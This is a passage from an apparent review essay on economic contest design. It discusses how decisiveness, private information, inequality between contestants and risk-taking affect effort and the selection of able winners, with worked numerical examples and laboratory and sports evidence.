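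Sahm concludes that the designer should choose an all-pay auction if selection matters enough, and otherwise an r low enough to produce less effort than the all-pay auction does. If the designer puts a fixed price on each dollar of effort, the formulas support the stronger conclusion that no r between 0 and 2 is ever the best choice. As r rises from zero, each extra million dollars of spending raises the stronger firm's chance of winning by more than the last. With ω = 0.5, the chance rises by 5.9 points per million dollars between r = 0 and r = 0.5, by 6.7 between 0.5 and 1, and by 7.9 between 1 and 1.18. Moving from r = 0 to an all-pay auction raises it by 25 points for $3 million, or 8.3 points per million. The designer should therefore use an all-pay auction if any spending is worthwhile at that price, and toss a coin otherwise.

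The choice then depends on how much the designer values a win by the stronger firm. If each dollar the firms spend counts as a dollar lost, the all-pay auction is better than the coin toss when that win is worth more than $12 million to the designer. At ω = 0.2, the threshold falls to $2.4 million because the stronger firm wins the auction more often and the firms spend less.

If ω = 0.5, a political party that wants to hold average spending in its primary to $2 million can select the stronger contender more often by randomizing between two procedures than by choosing an intermediate r. With r at about 0.71, average spending would be $2 million and the stronger contender would win 62% of the time. The party could instead announce, before anyone spends, that a public draw will select an all-pay auction with probability two-thirds and a coin toss with probability one-third. Average spending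 would again be $2 million, but the stronger contender would win 67% of the time. This wouldn't help a party that can never afford to exceed $2 million, since spending would average $3 million whenever the draw selected the all-pay auction.

### Selection and effort when ability is private

The all-pay auction reduces effort because the weaker firm knows it is weaker and often stays out. Yan (2024), in *Balancing Selection Efficiency and Societal Costs in Selective Contests*, studies a designer with the same two aims when contestants don't know their rivals' abilities. Yan finds that better selection almost always requires more effort, and that a designer who cares enough about reducing effort should add some randomness.

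His main example is school admission. A school has a fixed number of places and a larger number of applicants. Each applicant privately knows their own type, a number between 0 and 1 where 0 is the most able. Applicants choose either high effort or none, and high effort is easier for abler applicants. They learn nothing from the effort, so all of it is waste. The school sees who made the effort and can reward it as much or as little as it likes, but it must fill every place and give the same treatment to applicants who made the same choice.

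In equilibrium, only applicants with types below a cut-off, s, make the effort. Yan proves that, whatever the admission rule, this cut-off alone determines both the average cost of effort and the quality of those admitted. When the school chooses a rule, it is therefore choosing a point on a single curve relating cost to quality.

Raising the cut-off always costs more effort, but Yan says it is only "almost impossible" to improve one goal without harming the other, because selection doesn't always get better. Two things happen when the cut-off rises. The applicants who newly make the effort become more likely to get in, which helps only if they are better than average. To persuade them, the school also has to give effort a bigger reward, which helps every applicant already making it, and these are the abler ones. Selection improves as long as

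(μ − s) + ε(s) × (μ − average type below s) > 0

where μ is the average type of all applicants and ε(s) is the percentage rise in the cost of effort when the share of applicants below the cut-off rises by 1%. The first term turns negative once the marginal applicant is worse than average. The second is never negative.

Suppose two applicants compete for one place at a school. Their types are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and an applicant of type θ has to give up θ/2 of the value of the place to make the effort. If the school always prefers an applicant who made the effort to one who didn't, making it raises an applicant's chance of getting the place by one half, whatever the other applicant does. The effort is therefore worthwhile for every type, so both applicants make it and the school's choice is no better than a random draw. Each applicant gives up a quarter of the value of the place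 on average.

If the school draws lots one-third of the time and looks at effort otherwise, effort raises an applicant's chance by only one-third, and applicants with types above 2/3 stop making an effort. The average cost of effort falls from 0.25 to 0.11, and the average type of the applicant admitted improves from 0.50 to 0.43, compared with 0.33 if the school always picked the abler applicant. So in this range, more randomness improves both selection and welfare. If the school draws lots half the time, the average cost falls further, to 0.06, but the average type admitted worsens to 0.44. From there on, the school faces the trade-off that Yan describes as normal.

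Moderate randomness can therefore be the best policy in Yan's model, even for a designer who gives each unit of effort a fixed weight. In the Tullock contest, such a designer always prefers one extreme of randomness or the other. The models differ in what contestants know. In the Tullock contest, a more decisive rule can reduce effort by discouraging a rival who is known to be weak. No applicant in Yan's model is known to be weak, and the school can identify able applicants only by getting them to do something that others don't find worthwhile.

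Yan's single curve also depends on effort being all or nothing. If applicants could choose among many levels of effort, an abler one could stand out by working harder, and two rules that led the same people to make an effort could still reveal different amounts about them. His assumption that effort is pure waste fits cramming for an entrance exam better than drug research, where even a losing firm may learn something useful.

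### Private information in all-pay auctions

*Contest Architecture* (Moldovanu and Sela, 2004) also assumes that abilities are private, but it lets contestants choose any level of effort. Abilities all come from the same distribution, and the highest effort wins. In equilibrium, effort rises strictly with ability, so the most able contestant always wins. If each extra unit of effort is as burdensome to a contestant as the last, a single contest in which everyone competes for one prize also produces the most total effort of the designs compared, so the designer doesn't have to give up any effort to ensure that the most able contestant wins.

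This contrasts with the earlier result that the stronger of two firms wins only 75% of the time at ω = 0.5, even though both contests are fully decisive. When the firms know each other's strength, each has to randomise its budget to stay unpredictable, so the weaker firm sometimes spends more. When strength is private, the rival can't predict a firm's budget anyway, so the firm's spending can depend on its strength alone.

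Keeping firms' values private can both raise total effort and improve selection in an all-pay auction. In one example, two firms compete for the patent, and each firm's value is equally likely to be anything between zero and $8 million. If both values are public, the firm with the higher value wins 75% of the time, and total effort averages $2.22 million. If the values are private, a firm that values the patent at v million dollars spends v²/16 million, which is $1 million for a value of $4 million and $4 million for a value of $8 million. The firm with the higher value then always wins, and total effort averages $2.67 million.

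Selection is no longer perfect if the firms' values are known to come from different distributions. Kirkegaard (2010), in *Incomplete Information and Rent Dissipation in Deterministic Contests*, analyses two contestants whose private values follow distributions of the same shape but different widths. Suppose the stronger firm's value is equally likely to be anywhere between zero and $8 million, and the weaker firm's anywhere between zero and $4 million. In equilibrium, a weaker firm with a value of $4 million spends as much as a stronger firm with a value of $8 million, because neither firm would spend more than it needs to beat every budget its rival might choose. A weaker firm with a value of $3 million spends as much as a stronger firm with a value of $4.5 million, so it beats one with a value of $4 million.

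In this example, the firm with the higher value wins 87.5% of the time. When it loses, the winner is usually the firm from the weaker distribution, which spends aggressively when its value is high because it expects a strong rival. If the values were instead public and equal to $8 million and $4 million, the firm with the higher value would win only 75% of the time.

Kirkegaard also finds that private information reverses the usual effect of inequality on effort. When values are public, raising one firm's value from $4 million to $8 million while the other's stays at $4 million reduces total effort in an all-pay auction from $4 million to $3 million. When each firm's value is private and equally likely to fall anywhere between zero and a maximum, making the same change to the maximums raises total effort from $1.33 million to $1.73 million. Kirkegaard proves that if two firms start out equal,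 making one slightly stronger leads both to spend more on average. This holds however concentrated the distributions of values are, as long as every value down to zero remains possible. At least when the gap is small, then, inequality reduces effort only if contestants are sure who is stronger.

Neither paper varies r, so neither shows how total effort would change if a designer added luck to a contest with private information. But they weaken the case for adding it. In the two-firm model with public strengths, luck can restore effort lost to inequality between the firms. If strengths are private and drawn from similar distributions, inequality may not have reduced effort, and a less decisive rule would give up the all-pay auction's perfect selection.

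### Limits of the two-player formulas

Even when strengths are public, the derivation does not carry over to three or more firms. The formulas for p₁ and R depend on the ratio of budgets equaling ω, which is always true with two firms. With three or more, the ratio depends on who else is competing, and a change in r can also change which firms compete. Suppose the patent is worth $8 million to one firm and $4 million to each of two others in a lottery contest. The first spends $1.92 million and the others $0.64 million each, so the strongest firm outspends each rival three to one, although the patent is only twice as valuable to it. Adding the second weaker firm raises total effort from $2.67 million to $3.2 million and lowers the strongest firm's chance of winning from 67% to 60%.

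Firms may also compete on several fronts at once. Fan, Kuang and Lu (2026), in *Generalized Multidimensional Contests*, model two unequal players who fight n Tullock battles, with the prize depending on how many each one wins. They show that if r is no greater than 2/(n + 1), a unique equilibrium exists, and each player spreads effort evenly across the battles without randomizing. With three battles, this covers values of r up to 0.5. The single-contest formulas hold for r up to at least 1, so they can't simply be applied to each battle.

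In Sahm's model, the designer must treat both contestants alike and can only change r. This restriction matters because Ewerhart (2017) proves that a designer who can also favour one contestant always gets more total effort from a more accurate rule.

The hump-shaped curve is specific to Tullock's way of varying decisiveness. Amegashie's *A Nested Contest* instead mixes the two standard rules. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the patent goes to whichever firm spends more and a 95% chance that a lottery contest decides, and the firms must choose their budgets before they know which rule applies. At ω = 0.5 the stronger firm already outspends the weaker one, so it wins the 5% part without extra effort, and the weaker firm would have to double its budget to challenge for it. Both firms therefore treat that part as settled and spend 5% less than in a pure lottery. Total effort is $2.53 million,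 less than in the lottery ($2.67 million) or the all-pay auction ($3 million), and the stronger firm's chance of winning rises from 66.7% to 68.3%. Making a lottery slightly more decisive this way reduces total effort, whereas raising r slightly above 1 would increase it.

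## How weaker and stronger contestants respond

In the two-firm race, total effort falls past its peak because the weaker firm cuts back or stays out, which lets the stronger firm spend less and still expect to win. Economists call this fall in effort among unequal contestants the discouragement effect. The stronger contestant's part in it is complacency. Unlike a two-firm race, larger contests often have contestants in the middle who are close to winning, and more decisive rules can make them try harder while the weak give up and the strong ease off.

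### Contestants near and far from the standard

In *The Limits of Meritocracy* (2022), John Morgan, Justin Tumlinson and Felix Várdy model a contest with so many contestants that no single one affects the others' chances. A fixed share of contestants win equal prizes. Each contestant chooses how much to produce, their measured performance is that output multiplied by a luck factor, and the best performances win. The contest becomes more accurate, or more decisive, as luck varies less.

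In such a large field, individual luck averages out, so everyone can predict the lowest performance that will win a prize, which Morgan and colleagues call the standard. Extra output helps only if it carries a contestant over the standard, so the incentive to produce more depends on how far the contestant already is from it. Suppose the logarithm of luck is normally distributed and its standard deviation falls from 1 to 0.5. The table shows what happens to three contestants if everyone's output and the standard stay the same.

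| Output compared with the standard | Chance of winning, more luck | Chance of winning, less luck | Gain from 1% more output, more luck | Gain from 1% more output, less luck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A quarter | 8% | 0.3% | 0.15 points | 0.02 points |
| Equal | 50% | 50% | 0.40 points | 0.80 points |
| Four times | 92% | 99.7% | 0.15 points | 0.02 points |

The weak contestant now has almost no chance of winning by luck, and the strong contestant produces far more than is needed to guard against bad luck. Both therefore have less incentive to produce another unit, while the incentive doubles for the contestant at the standard. In this example, the incentive rises for anyone who produces between about half and double the standard, and falls for everyone else.

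Contestants then adjust their output, and some drop out. Morgan and colleagues split the resulting change in total output into three parts. One, the competition effect, is the extra output that greater accuracy would produce if all contestants were equal and took part. If the cost of producing rises with the square of output, removing 1% of the luck raises output by 0.5% through this effect.

The attrition effect is the output lost when contestants drop out. It includes an indirect effect on the remaining contestants, because dropouts lower the standard. Those who were relying on luck to reach the standard are now closer to it and work harder, but those who were comfortably above it can ease off.

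The heterogeneity effect is the change in output that results from the different responses of the weak, middling and strong contestants who remain. Morgan and colleagues prove that this effect is always negative if a 1% increase in output raises marginal cost by the same percentage at every level of output and ability. The weak and the strong then cut their combined output by more than the middling contestants add. If marginal cost rose more slowly for contestants near the standard, they would respond more strongly to the new incentive, and the effect could be positive.

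### When perfect accuracy is best

Too much accuracy can reduce output even when all contestants are equally able. Suppose a firm offers 500 bonuses of $10,000 to 1,000 equally able employees. As the firm measures performance more accurately, everyone works harder, until each employee is doing work that costs them $5,000 for an even chance of a bonus. They now only break even, so any further increase in accuracy makes some give up. If measurement is perfect, 500 employees each do work that costs them $10,000 and the rest do nothing.

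If the cost of work rises with the square of output, each of the 500 remaining employees bears twice the cost but produces only 1.41 times as much. Total output is 29% lower than when all 1,000 were working, and the employees still only break even. If each unit of output costs the same as the last, the 500 each produce twice as much and total output doesn't change. This matches the two-firm contest with equal firms and constant costs, in which total effort stays the same however far r rises above 2.

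Dropouts reduce total output less when abilities differ, because the least able contestants drop out first and they weren't producing much. Morgan and colleagues give an example where half the contestants win, luck follows a normal distribution, and cost rises with output to the power 1.75. When abilities differ slightly, total output is highest at the level of luck where contestants start to drop out, as it is when abilities are equal. When abilities differ moderately, the extra competition among those who remain outweighs the output lost from dropouts, and total output is highest with no luck. When abilities differ a lot, total output is again highest with some luck.

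Luck becomes useful again in very unequal contests because it prevents complacency. As luck disappears, everyone who still competes produces barely more than the standard, even those who could easily produce several times as much. The ablest contestants would otherwise produce most of the output, so the organiser loses more from their restraint than it gains from contestants of middling ability.

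Perfect accuracy also selects the most able contestants in this model. If half the contestants can win, the less able half drop out and the more able half take all the prizes. An organiser who wants both output and able winners therefore faces no trade-off when abilities differ moderately. There is a trade-off when abilities differ a great deal, or when they differ very little and marginal cost is rising. In the two-firm race, the trade-off only gets worse as the firms become more unequal, because the weaker firm is the stronger one's only competition and the stronger firm can relax if it drops out. In a large contest with moderate differences, the contestants who remain still have close rivals.

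Morgan and colleagues find that when contestants are equal and the prize budget is fixed, an organiser who offers more and smaller prizes should also measure performance more accurately. If nearly everyone wins, people will work only if the organiser can reliably identify the few who didn't work. An organiser who benefits only from the winners' work should always choose perfect accuracy when contestants are equal, because the people who drop out were not going to contribute anyway.

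The paper suggests that these results could explain why some technology companies collect detailed data on employees' performance but commit not to use it to rank them. A company that hires selectively has staff of similar ability, and more accurate rankings might make some of them give up. The paper also discusses the weighted lottery that Dutch universities have used for oversubscribed courses, in which better school grades raise an applicant's chance of a place but don't guarantee one. The official reason for the lottery was fairness, but it may also have kept weaker pupils studying and stopped stronger ones from relaxing, though this is a prediction of the model and wasn't measured.

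### Does inequality really lower effort?

Drugov and Ryvkin (2020), in *Hunting for the discouragement effect in contests*, argue that the discouragement effect, the general claim that inequality between contestants lowers total effort, has no robust theoretical foundation in static contests, where everyone chooses effort once. People often use this claim to justify levelling, or making contestants more equal in strength. Drugov and Ryvkin test it by keeping the rules of the contest fixed and varying the contestants' strengths.

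Their counterexample has two players and a prize worth 1. Player 1's chance of winning is

p₁ = ½ + t e₁ − e₂/t

where e₁ and e₂ are the players' efforts and t is player 1's advantage. At t = 1 the players are equal. A higher t makes player 1's effort more effective and player 2's less effective. Suppose that effort e costs 2e², so its marginal cost is 4e. Player 1 raises its effort until 4e₁ = t, and player 2 until 4e₂ = 1/t. Total effort is then

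e₁ + e₂ = (t + 1/t)/4

which is lowest when the players are equal. At t = 1, each player's effort is 0.25, for a total of 0.50. At t = 1.4, the stronger player's effort is 0.35 and the weaker player's is 0.18, so the total rises to 0.53, and the stronger player wins 86% of the time. (Drugov and Ryvkin use a cost of e²/2, but the weaker player would then make a loss and do better with no effort at all. A cost of 2e² avoids this problem without changing their point.)

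The example works because luck is uniform, so every size of lucky break within a certain range is equally likely. An extra unit of effort then adds the same amount to a player's chance of winning whether the contest is close or lopsided. In Tullock's formula, by contrast, the gain from extra effort is proportional to p₁p₂, which shrinks as one side pulls ahead. With uniform luck, a more decisive rule makes both players work harder until the weaker one can no longer break even.

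Total effort rises in this example, rather than staying the same, because of how the example defines inequality. An advantage of 1.4 makes the stronger player's effort 40% more effective and the weaker player's 29% less effective. If the weaker player's effort were 40% less effective instead, the two changes would cancel out and total effort would stay at 0.50.

The definition of inequality also matters in an ordinary lottery contest. The table shows four ways that two equal firms competing for a patent could become unequal. In the first three, one firm ends up valuing the patent at $8 million and the other at $4 million.

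| What changes | Stronger firm's spending | Weaker firm's spending | Total effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| One firm's value falls from $8m to $4m | $2.00m to $1.78m | $2.00m to $0.89m | $4.00m to $2.67m |
| One firm's value rises from $4m to $8m | $1.00m to $1.78m | $1.00m to $0.89m | $2.00m to $2.67m |
| Values move from $6m each to $8m and $4m | $1.50m to $1.78m | $1.50m to $0.89m | $3.00m to $2.67m |
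| One firm gets half as much research per dollar (both values $8m) | $2.00m to $1.78m | $2.00m to $1.78m | $4.00m to $3.56m |

The weaker firm spends less in every row, but total effort rises in the second row because the stronger firm adds more than the weaker one cuts. Drugov and Ryvkin show that when firms differ in how much they value the prize, total effort in a lottery contest is half the harmonic mean of the two values, an average that gives more weight to the lower one. Making the values more unequal therefore reduces total effort if their ordinary average stays the same, but has no effect if their harmonic mean stays the same.

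The weaker contestant cuts back and the stronger one follows, as in the usual account, only in the first and last rows. Drugov and Ryvkin argue that it is unusual for both contestants to cut back when only their relative strength matters. In most such models, a small inequality raises one contestant's effort and lowers the other's.

Their criticism weakens the case for levelling more than the claim that decisive rules can reduce effort. A designer who changes r takes the firms' strengths as given, so it doesn't matter which equal contest would make a fair comparison. The second row of the table even supports the claim. Raising one firm's value from $4 million to $8 million increases total effort by $0.67 million in a lottery contest but reduces it by $1 million in an all-pay auction. Inequality discourages effort more when the rules are more decisive, at least if the firms know each other's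 strength.

### When the stronger contestant doesn't try harder

In a patent race, a firm that values the patent more has more reason to spend on research. A firm that only has better scientists may not, since their skill could make up for a smaller budget. In *Simple Equilibria in General Contests*, Bastani, Giebe and Gürtler (2021) study two contestants whose output depends on effort and skill. Everyone knows the range of skill each contestant may have, but nobody knows either contestant's exact skill, not even the contestants themselves. If the prize and the cost of effort are the same for both, there is always an equilibrium in which they make the same effort, however unequal their expected skills are.

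If both contestants make the same effort, a little more from either one changes the result only if their skills turn out to be almost identical. The chance of such a near tie is the same for both, so the weaker contestant has as much incentive to try harder as the stronger one.

Inequality affects effort in this model by making near ties more or less likely, or by changing what effort can achieve when they occur. In one example, output is skill plus effort, and both contestants have an average skill of 0.75. One contestant's skill is exponentially distributed, so low values are the most common, and the other's is uniform between 0.5 and 1. If the second contestant becomes weaker and the range shifts to between 0.44 and 0.94, near ties become more likely and each contestant's effort rises from 0.50 to 0.54.

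In another example, output is skill times effort, and each contestant's skill follows a normal distribution with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 1. Raising one mean to 1.5 makes near ties less likely, but effort rises from 0.38 to 0.47 because the remaining near ties tend to occur at higher levels of skill, where effort is more productive. The result again depends on how inequality is defined. If one mean rises to 1 and the other falls to 0, the gap between the means is still 1, but the formula gives an effort of only 0.33.

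More uncertainty about a contestant's skill can also raise effort in Bastani and colleagues' model. When output is skill plus effort, both contestants have an average skill of 1, and the first contestant's skill is exponentially distributed, widening the range of the second contestant's skill from 0.5–1.5 to 0–2 raises effort from 0.38 to 0.43. They suggest that an employer might therefore benefit from hiring someone whose ability is hard to judge. This advice relies on the exponential distribution, in which low skill is the most common. If both contestants' skills were normally distributed with the same mean, widening either distribution would make near ties less likely and reduce effort in this additive model.

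Equal effort is generally impossible once there are three or more unequal contestants. Giebe and Gürtler (2024), in *Player strength and effort in contests*, find that who works hardest then depends on the number of prizes. In their examples, output is skill plus effort, and the contestants' average skills are 2, 1, 0.67 and, if there is a fourth, 0.5. The size of the prizes and the cost of effort vary between examples, so efforts can be compared only within a row.

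| Contest | Strongest | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three contestants, one prize | 0.148 | 0.133 | 0.107 | |
| Three contestants, two equal prizes | 0.195 | 0.308 | 0.339 | |
| Four contestants, two equal prizes | 0.180 | 0.278 | 0.312 | 0.301 |

If there is only one prize, a contestant's effort is wasted whenever they face a rival they cannot beat. Strong contestants face such rivals less often, so they have more reason to try. If everyone except the last contestant wins, effort is wasted whenever at least one rival is certain to do worse. Strong contestants can therefore often relax, while the weakest has to work to avoid last place. With two prizes for four contestants, the third strongest works hardest, much like the contestants near the standard in Morgan and colleagues' model.

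A patent race has one prize, so on this account the firm with better scientists should still try harder if it has at least two rivals. Other kinds of advantage can have the opposite effect. Giebe and Gürtler cite work by Kai Konrad and Christian Seel on all-pay auctions in which the stronger contestant has a head start and makes less effort on average than its rival.

Of these modelling choices, the distribution of luck matters most for whether a more decisive rule would discourage weaker contestants. If small differences in luck are the most common, as in Tullock's formula, the reward for effort shrinks as one contestant pulls ahead, and it shrinks faster when the rules are more decisive. If luck is uniformly distributed, the reward doesn't shrink until the result is nearly certain. The shape of the cost function matters most in large contests, where it determines whether the remaining contestants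 can replace the output of those who drop out. Whether strength raises the value of winning or adds directly to output mainly affects who reduces their effort.

### More unequal prizes

An organiser can also make a contest more competitive by giving a larger share of the prize money to the top performers. Baranski and Goel (2025), in *The effect of competition in contests*, study this change when the ranking depends on effort alone. If all contestants have the same known ability, more unequal prizes reduce effort when marginal cost is rising, increase it when marginal cost is falling, and have no effect when it is constant. Among equal contestants, increasing accuracy beyond the point where people start dropping out has the same three effects, because both changes concentrate effort among fewer contestants, which is inefficient if each extra unit of effort costs more than the last.

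Baranski and Goel then assume that each contestant's ability is private and comes from a fixed list of possible abilities. If marginal cost is constant, moving money from any lower prize to first prize always raises expected effort. Moving money up from one lower prize to another encourages able contestants and discourages weak ones, so the overall effect depends on how common each type is. For example, with 11 contestants who are each either able or weak, moving money from sixth place to fifth raises expected effort if each contestant has less than a 60% chance of being weak, and reduces it if the chance is higher.

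In this model, stronger contestants outperform weaker ones whatever the prizes are, so the organiser can use prizes to increase effort without making the selection worse. This relies on the ranking not depending on luck and on everyone's ability being drawn from the same distribution.

### Laboratory and field evidence

Cason, Masters and Sheremeta (2020), in *Winner-take-all and proportional-prize contests*, tested how decisiveness affects effort among equal contestants. In their experiment, 144 Purdue University undergraduates each played 20 rounds under each of three rules, and were randomly paired again each round. Each student chose an effort e between 0 and 100, at a cost of e²/100, and competed for a prize of 100 francs ($2.50). A student's performance was their effort multiplied by a random number.

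Under the most decisive rule, the better performance won. In the lottery, each student's chance of winning equaled their share of the pair's combined performance. Under the third rule, the students split the prize in those same proportions. The random numbers ranged from 0.5 to 1.5 in half of the sessions and from 0 to 2 in the others.

| Rule | Range of luck | Predicted effort | Average effort |
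|---|---|---|---|
| Better performance wins | Narrow | 70.7 | 62.4 |
| Better performance wins | Wide | 50.0 | 51.2 |
| Lottery | Narrow | 34.6 | 51.3 |
| Lottery | Wide | 31.1 | 46.1 |
| Shared prize | Narrow | 34.6 | 45.2 |
| Shared prize | Wide | 31.1 | 42.4 |

The students worked harder when the better performance won than in the lottery, and harder when luck varied less, as the theory predicts. But the gap between the two rules was much smaller than predicted. With a narrow range of luck, the decisive rule should have roughly doubled effort, but it raised effort by only 22%. Cason and colleagues suggest that some students may have been drawn to the middle of the scale, and average effort was closer to 50 than predicted wherever the prediction was far from 50. If so, the experiment probably understates how much decisiveness matters to people who understand the contest well.

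As in earlier lottery experiments, some students seemed to like winning for its own sake. Nearly 60% made a costly effort when the prize was zero, and those who spent the most in that contest also tended to work harder in the others. Students with a stronger preference for safe payments over gambles made less effort under all three rules. The equilibrium predictions include neither of these preferences, because they assume that contestants care only about their expected earnings.

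The students all had the same costs and the same prize, so the experiment can't show whether decisive rules discourage weaker contestants. Cason and colleagues report that other experiments, on rank-order tournaments, all-pay auctions and lottery contests, substantially support the discouragement effect, in which weaker people try less against stronger opponents. One of the all-pay experiments, by Aniol Llorente-Saguer and colleagues, also examined bid caps and tie-breaking rules. This evidence supports part of the mechanism, but the trade-off also requires that a more decisive rule make the effect strong enough to reduce total effort. Testing that means changing the rule while the contestants are unequal.

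Outside the laboratory, researchers have mostly looked for a superstar effect, a change in other athletes' performance when an exceptionally strong rival takes part. Drugov and Ryvkin describe the results as mixed. The best-known study, Jennifer Brown's *Quitters Never Win* (2011), found that professional golfers did worse when they competed with Tiger Woods. Robert Connolly and Richard Rendleman later re-examined the evidence and disputed her conclusion. Eren Bilen and Alexander Matros also found a negative effect in chess. However, Brian Hill found that strong rivals improved performance in sprinting and in track and field more widely, and Shoko Yamane and Ryohei Hayashi found the same in swimming.

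The contrast between sports may be partly due to how the athletes compete. Runners and swimmers can see a faster rival beside them and try to keep up, a benefit that none of these models include. Most sporting events also reward more than first place, so a superstar who is almost certain to win may leave the competition for the other places nearly unchanged. These studies measure performance rather than effort, and a golfer who attempts riskier shots because ordinary ones won't beat a superstar may score worse without trying any less.

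## When a more competitive contest picks a weaker winner

In the two-firm drug race, a more decisive rule never made the stronger firm less likely to win. That result assumes that the firms choose how much to spend but not how risky their research is, care only about average profit, and have no other race to enter. Without any one of these assumptions, a more competitive contest can favour the weaker contestant.

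A contest can become more competitive through a more decisive rule, more rivals, fewer places for the same number of contestants, or a larger prize. Only the first changes r, and most of the results below concern the other three.

### Gambling on a long shot

*Risk Taking in Selection Contests* (Hvide and Kristiansen, 2000) studies contestants who choose how much risk to take instead of how much effort to make. The best result always wins, so the rule is fully decisive throughout, and the paper varies the number and quality of the rivals. Each contestant is either strong or weak and knows its own type but not its rivals' types. A strong contestant that plays safe always beats a weak one that plays safe. A contestant that takes the risk gets either the best possible result or the worst, and a strong contestant is more likely to get the best.

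Suppose each firm in the drug race is equally likely to be strong or weak, and can choose either routine research or a long shot. A long shot produces a breakthrough 20% of the time for a weak firm and 25% for a strong one, and otherwise produces nothing. A breakthrough beats any routine drug, and a random draw settles ties.

With two firms, a weak firm that does routine research wins only if its rival is also weak and it wins the draw between them, which happens 25% of the time. The long shot would win 20% of the time, so the firm stays with routine research. If a third firm joins and all three do routine research, a weak firm wins only if both rivals are weak and it wins a three-way draw, which happens 8% of the time. The long shot is now much better.

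| Number of firms | Weak firms choose | Strong firms choose | Chance of a strong winner if all did routine research | Chance of a strong winner in equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Routine | Routine | 75.0% | 75.0% |
| 3 | Long shot | Routine | 87.5% | 66.5% |
| 4 | Long shot | Routine | 93.8% | 63.1% |
| 5 | Long shot | Routine | 96.9% | 58.0% |
| Very many | Long shot | Long shot | Nearly 100% | 55.6% |

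A larger field is more likely to contain a strong firm, as the fourth column shows. Hvide and Kristiansen call this the statistical effect. The equilibrium effect is the change in how much risk the firms take, and in this example it outweighs the statistical effect. A strong firm that sticks to routine research loses 20% of the time against one weak rival taking a long shot, 36% against two and 59% against four. In a very large field, some firm is almost certain to have a breakthrough, so strong firms have to take long shots too, and their only remaining advantage is that theirs succeed slightly more often.

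Better rivals, like more rivals, can make a strong winner less likely. In the race between two firms, weak firms switch to the long shot once the probability that a rival is strong exceeds 60%. If that probability rises from 59% to 61%, the chance of a strong winner falls from 83% to 75%. Hvide and Kristiansen point out that an organiser might therefore do better by keeping out candidates who are likely to be strong. But if the probability rises further, to 75%, the chance of a strong winner reaches 86%, which is higher than before the switch.

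These examples show that a larger or better field can make selection worse, but they do not show that it usually does. The effect depends heavily on which gambles contestants can take. Hvide and Kristiansen also considered contestants whose results follow a normal distribution and who can make the spread as wide as they like without penalty. The weak contestants then widen it without limit, and the contest becomes a random draw however able the strong contestants are.

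### When a lower bar selects better

In *Less competition, more meritocracy?*, Fang and Noe (2018) allow a much wider choice of gambles. Each contestant's average performance depends on ability, but contestants can choose any spread of results around that average as long as no result is below zero. The best performers win the available places, so the rule is again fully decisive. An earlier version, *Lowering the bar and limiting the field*, gives examples such as fund managers who make their portfolios riskier to climb a league table and presidents who start a war when they fear losing an election.

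A weak contestant can always copy a strong one's spread of results some of the time and score zero otherwise. If the strength ratio, ω, is 0.5, it can copy the strong one half the time without changing its own average. In equilibrium, it must therefore have at least half the strong contestant's chance of a place. It may do better by conceding, which means aiming only to beat other weak contestants and leaving the first places to the strong ones. Selection is as good as it can be when weak contestants concede, but when they gamble on imitating the strong, each strong contestant's chance of a place is only 1/ω times each weak one's.

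Suppose eight people compete for promotion. Each is equally likely to be strong or weak, and strong people perform twice as well on average. The organiser cares equally about promoting strong people and not promoting weak ones. The table gives Fang and Noe's results for this case.

| Places | Strong and weak promoted if the strong always came first | Weak contestants | Strong and weak promoted in the contest | Strong minus weak |
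|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 and 0.00 | Gamble | 0.67 and 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 4 | 3.45 and 0.55 | Gamble | 2.67 and 1.33 | 1.33 |
| 5 | 3.82 and 1.18 | Gamble | 3.33 and 1.67 | 1.67 |
| 6 | 3.96 and 2.04 | Concede | 3.96 and 2.04 | 1.92 |
| 7 | 4.00 and 3.00 | Concede | 4.00 and 3.00 | 0.99 |

If strong people always finished ahead of weak ones, four promotion places would be best. In the actual contest, six are best, even though the person who finishes sixth is about 85% likely to be weak. With five places, a weak person has a 42% chance of promotion by gambling and a 30% chance by conceding. With six places, the chances are 50% by gambling and 51% by conceding, so weak people stop gambling and almost all the strong ones are promoted.

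The lower bar helps because the organiser finds more strong people without accepting a noticeably larger share of weak ones. About two-thirds of the people promoted are strong whether there are four places or six, so their average quality doesn't rise. An organiser with only one job to fill can't use this method.

An organiser with a fixed number of places can still make the contest less competitive. Fang and Noe suggest that a university with too many applicants could approve more people than it can admit and then draw lots among them. In the example, an organiser with four places could approve the top five and pick four at random. It would still get 2.67 strong people on average, the same as if it took the top four, and weak applicants would have less reason to gamble.

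A larger field is less harmful here than in Hvide and Kristiansen's model. Suppose there is one place, half of all potential contestants are strong, and strong contestants perform four times as well as weak ones on average. With two contestants, the weak concede and the winner is strong 75% of the time. With three or more, the weak gamble and the winner is strong 80% of the time, however many take part. If a strong contestant always won when one took part, this figure would reach 99.9% with ten contestants. A larger field usually keeps improving the winner's expected ability when contestants can't choose how much risk to take, but here the improvement stops once the weak start to gamble.

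In Fang and Noe's model, a smaller field never improves selection if newcomers are as good on average as the people already competing, but it can if newcomers are worse on average. A company that considers only its own managers for chief executive may therefore choose better than one that also considers outsiders, even though the best candidate might be an outsider.

Gambling also makes it hard to find a few able people in a large pool. Suppose only a fifth of applicants are strong and perform twice as well as the rest. If weak applicants gamble, each winner has only a one-in-three chance of being strong. Fang and Noe show that adding applicants or cutting places doesn't help, because weak applicants then gamble even more readily. An organiser that loses as much from a weak winner as it gains from a strong one is better off not holding the contest.

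The main results still hold in an extension of the model where contestants can also work to improve their average performance. If a strong contestant needs half as much effort as a weak one to reach a given performance, and the effort needed rises with the square of performance, strong contestants perform twice as well when the weak gamble. If it rises with the cube, they perform only 1.41 times as well, and in a pool that is half strong, the chance that a winner is strong falls from 67% to 59%. Selection is therefore worst where the effort needed rises steeply as performance improves, which Fang and Noe think is true of fund managers trying to beat the market.

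Weak contestants do not always gamble. *Skewing the odds* finds that when abilities differ enough, they choose low-risk performances that never beat a strong rival, so selection is perfect. Gambling is a bigger problem when abilities are close enough that the weak have a reasonable chance of catching the strong.

### Does a more decisive rule lead to more gambling?

Both of these models keep the rule fixed, so they don't show what happens when r rises. Spadoni and Potters (2018), in *The Effect of Competition on Risk Taking in Contests*, varied the rule and the number of rivals separately in a laboratory experiment with 178 people. In each of 20 rounds, each person chose how many of 100 boxes to open. One box held a red chip and the rest held green chips. Green chips helped to win a prize of 1,000 points, but the red chip destroyed all the green ones and deducted a further 50 points, so opening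 more boxes was riskier. Under one rule, a person's chance of winning was their share of all the green chips (r = 1). Under the other, the person with the most green chips won.

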